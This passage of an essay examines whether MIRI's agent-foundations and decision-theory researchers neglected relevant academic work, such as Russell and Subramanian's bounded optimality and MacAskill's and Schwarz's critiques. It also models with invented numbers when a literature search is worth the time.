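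Vanessa Kosoy supported MIRI's line of research but still faulted it for neglecting earlier work. In a forum discussion about where alignment research should go next, she called the broad goals of agent foundations "load-bearing for any serious approach to AI alignment". She said MIRI had made important progress and that she was indebted to it for its support. But she also listed "insufficient engagement with prior research (due to hubris)" among its faults, and thought it had missed an opportunity to do much more. When a reader asked what MIRI had neglected, the reply named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, which studies how to keep a system such as an aircraft on course.

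Her judgment deserves more weight than a similar complaint from someone who thinks the subject is pointless, because she works on these problems herself and had little to gain by belittling them. She wrote that she had mostly felt uncomfortable saying such things while MIRI was paying her, although nobody there had ever pressed her to keep quiet.

The reply listed fields but no particular papers, so the charge is difficult to check. However, Open Philanthropy's reviewers had given examples for two of the fields in 2016, from online learning (a branch of learning theory) and proof complexity. Another comment in the same discussion cited those reviews as evidence of a "not invented here" mindset at MIRI.

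### Whether academics ask which program to build

MacAskill gives some support to the claim that academics ask different questions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he uses chess to distinguish a standard for success from advice on how to meet it. The standard is checkmating your opponent's king, but a player who thought only about that would do worse than one who followed rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. Philosophers call the standard a criterion of rightness and the advice a decision procedure.

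MacAskill wrote that academic decision theorists tend to study which actions are rational and don't talk much about what sort of agent to become. He considered the rationalist community's interest in this second question a strength. He also thought that the best procedure to code into an AI would be far messier than causal, evidential or functional decision theory, and would depend on the machine's computing resources. Some academics, however, have asked what sort of agent to become.

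In his published comments on the paper he had refereed, Schwarz considered which decision rule an engineer should choose to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. He answered that the engineer should build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares what happens to others.

He illustrated this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her clone, whom the police have arrested. If she is selfish, she should confess. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she looks at the total (her own years come first in each sum):

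| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 1 + 1 = 2 years | 10 + 0 = 10 years |
| She confesses | 0 + 10 = 10 years | 5 + 5 = 10 years |

Now silence is never worse and may be much better. The engineer gets cooperation by changing what the agent wants and doesn't need a new decision theory. Schwarz said others had told this story well, and recommended Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and a chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*. A researcher who skipped philosophy because philosophers don't design agents would miss both the proposal and the books.

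Computer scientists have asked the question even more directly. In 1995, five years before MIRI existed, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian published "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They objected that the theory of AI was built around perfect rationality, which no real machine can achieve. They proposed to ask which program a limited machine should run. For a machine M in an environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

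the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E),

where V(l, M, E) is the score that M can expect in E if it runs l.

Their main illustration was a mail-sorting facility, simplified here with invented numbers. A letter arrives every five seconds. A quick program keeps up and sorts 70% of the letters correctly. A careful program gets 95% right but needs ten seconds for each, so it misses every other letter. Out of 100 letters, the quick program sorts 70 correctly and the careful one 47.5 on average. If these are the only two programs available, the quick one is bounded-optimal, although the careful one makes better decisions. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program can keep up and sorts 95 correctly, so it becomes the better choice.

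Because the best program can change with every improvement in hardware, Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine once the problems are hard enough. The article ends by relating their approach to similar trends in philosophy, economics and game theory, so it would have been a useful starting point for a researcher interested in the design question.

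Bounded optimality doesn't answer most of MIRI's questions. The definition takes the score as given, while a large part of the alignment problem is that nobody knows how to write down what people want. It also doesn't specify what probability a reasoner should give to an unproved statement. Other academics had worked on further parts of the design problem, including programs whose opponents can read their code (Tennenholtz) and machines that rewrite their own code (Schmidhuber).

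Academics do ask which program to build. A narrower claim may be true, such as that no academic had worked out which program to run on a limited machine that must reason about copies of itself. But nobody can tell without looking at the work of Russell, Subramanian, Tennenholtz, Schmidhuber and similar researchers.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, opens with a claim that needs similar care. According to its abstract, traditional models treat the agent "as though it is cleanly separated from its environment". Agents in these models can represent their surroundings in every detail and needn't reason about themselves. This fairly describes much of the theory of choice. But Schmidhuber's machines reason about their own code, and philosophers have argued for decades about what you should believe about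 your own choice while making it. Although the word "traditional" allows for these exceptions, they are the works a reader of the survey would most want to hear about.

Sometimes forum researchers and academics ask the same question and differ only in approach. Judea Pearl's methods for studying causes start from a list of variables, such as rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and work out which could affect which. Scott Garrabrant's "finite factored sets" don't take such a list as given. A commenter on the forum pointed out that many academics were already asking what it means to study causality without "pre-defined variables", and had seen no mention of their work in any post on Garrabrant's framework. The commenter thought the framework might still contribute something new, but probably only if the people developing it knew the existing research.

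MIRI's authors have also tried to answer the philosophers' own question. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, describes causal and evidential decision theory as the leading "theories of rational action" and offers functional decision theory as a new one that handles the counterexamples to both. A contributor to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* explained a choice of terminology in the earlier paper by Yudkowsky and Soares by saying that the paper was "written for mainstream philosophers". Authors who address philosophers on their own question can't also claim that the philosophers' earlier answers were about a different one.

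Forum writers still disagree about which question functional decision theory answers. In 2026 a reader told Schmied, who writes about decision theory, that the algorithm that is rational to choose doesn't necessarily output the rational act. Schmied replied that the theory's supporters think the act itself is correct, not just the algorithm, and he agreed with them.

In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposed treating the disputed cases as a matter of something like cooperating with your past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. One commenter did not want to concede the dispute over what "rational" means, and thought winning it was much more important than making the theory's advice easier to accept. Gauthier is a direct competitor to anyone who wants to win that dispute.

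### How much searching is worthwhile

A defender of thin citation has a good case even if academics sometimes ask the same questions. Nobody can read everything, and a researcher who samples a literature and finds little of use may reasonably stop. Searching is especially laborious for agent foundations, which draws on several disciplines. Researchers may also have good reason to expect little from some fields.

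Muehlhauser had good grounds for expecting little from the machine ethics literature, because he had read most of it first, but his verdict doesn't extend to logic or game theory. Shlegeris had weaker grounds for his low expectations of philosophers. He thought they were often ineffective at answering the questions he cared about, partly because he had seen effective altruists do so well in ethics. That is some evidence about philosophers in general, but little evidence about whether Gauthier had a useful idea about plans. Soares complained that AI had no venue for small gains in clarity. If he was right, that is another reason to expect less from AI journals.

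All these points bear on how likely a search is to pay off. Suppose a search takes 10 hours and would save the author 100 hours if it turned up something useful. If the chance of that is p, the author's average gain is

100p − 10 hours.

With a 20% chance, the search takes 10 hours and saves an average of 20, for a net gain of 10 hours. It breaks even at 10%.

Readers benefit too. Suppose 50 of them would each spend two hours on a duplicated result that an older source explains better. A successful search saves them 100 hours altogether, and the total gain is 200p − 10 hours.

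| Chance of finding something useful | Author's average gain | Gain with 50 readers included |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| 10% | 0 | 10 hours |
| 5% | −5 hours | 0 |
| 2% | −8 hours | −6 hours |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the two sides have to disagree about how likely a search is to find useful work. If the chance is 2%, the defender is right to skip the search, even counting readers' time, but at 20% the critic is right. An author who searched four disciplines with a 5% chance in each would spend 40 hours to save 20 on average, and might reasonably object to a critic who demanded it.

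An author who searches only after finishing the work has already spent the 100 hours, so the search can save only the readers' time. At a 20% chance, a search that takes the author 10 hours would save readers 20 hours on average but save the author none. This may be why authors who leave the references until the end search so little.

Theorists can underestimate the chance of finding useful prior work if they think only of complete answers. There may be only a 2% chance that an economist has solved a theorist's problem, but the chance that an economist has published a useful tool, or an objection that would change the theorist's approach, could be several times higher. Löb's theorem would count as useful prior work, though Löb had answered a different question.

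Sampling can help when the author doesn't know which situation applies. Suppose a field is equally likely to be a promising one, with a 20% chance of success, or a barren one, with a 1% chance. Searching without knowing which gains the author 10 hours in the promising case and loses 9 in the barren one, for an average gain of only half an hour. Now suppose that an hour's conversation with a specialist would reveal which it is. The author then searches only in the promising case, and the average gain is

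0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 hours.

A real conversation would be less reliable. Still, the example supports the idea that a theorist needn't survey a whole literature before deciding to leave it alone, and it shows that the theorist should usually spend at least the hour.

### What the defense excuses

The calculation covers citation only as a way to save time, but citation also gives credit, leads readers to objections and shows them what is new. The defense that the questions are different works better for some of these purposes than for others.

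Whoever had an idea first deserves credit for it, whatever their purpose. MIRI's researchers credit Löb for his theorem, and his not working on AI would be no reason to leave him out. Asking different questions is an unnecessary defense when two ideas are different, since no credit is due, and it doesn't excuse a missing citation when they are substantially the same, as Gauthier's early proposal and functional decision theory arguably are.

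Objections have to be judged case by case. Many philosophers reject functional decision theory because they think it is plainly irrational to take one box when you can see money in both, but that objection may not matter to an engineer who only wants a machine that ends up rich.

Other objections are at least as serious for the engineer. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same algorithm in different notation if people in the foreign country use it for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks the physical machines alone don't settle which interpretation is right.

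Functional decision theory tells you to imagine your choice changing wherever the same algorithm runs, so it needs a way to tell where that algorithm is running. A philosopher can discuss examples without settling this, but an engineer building a machine that follows the theory has to give it some way to decide which other machines are running its algorithm. MacAskill mentions an existing literature on when two physical processes perform the same computation. Although that literature is mostly about a different question, an AI designer who used the theory would need it.

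The defense is most convincing when the concern is duplicated effort. The further a theorist's question is from what academics have studied, the less likely academics are to have answered it already. MIRI's researchers would probably have had to work out for themselves that FairBots cooperate, however much game theory they had read. An author in that position can search briefly, say where they looked and return to the proof.

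An author who claims to be asking a different question has more reason to cite earlier work when telling readers what is new. Readers can't assess the claim unless the author names that work and describes its question. Chan made a similar point when he said that a good related-work section often explains why the academic research falls short.

An author could explain briefly that Gauthier asked which dispositions serve the person who has them, while functional decision theory is about what a program should output when copies and predictors may also be running it. A philosopher who thought the difference was smaller could then say so. Soares and Fallenstein had already made this kind of comparison in 2015, using their example of the stolen source code.
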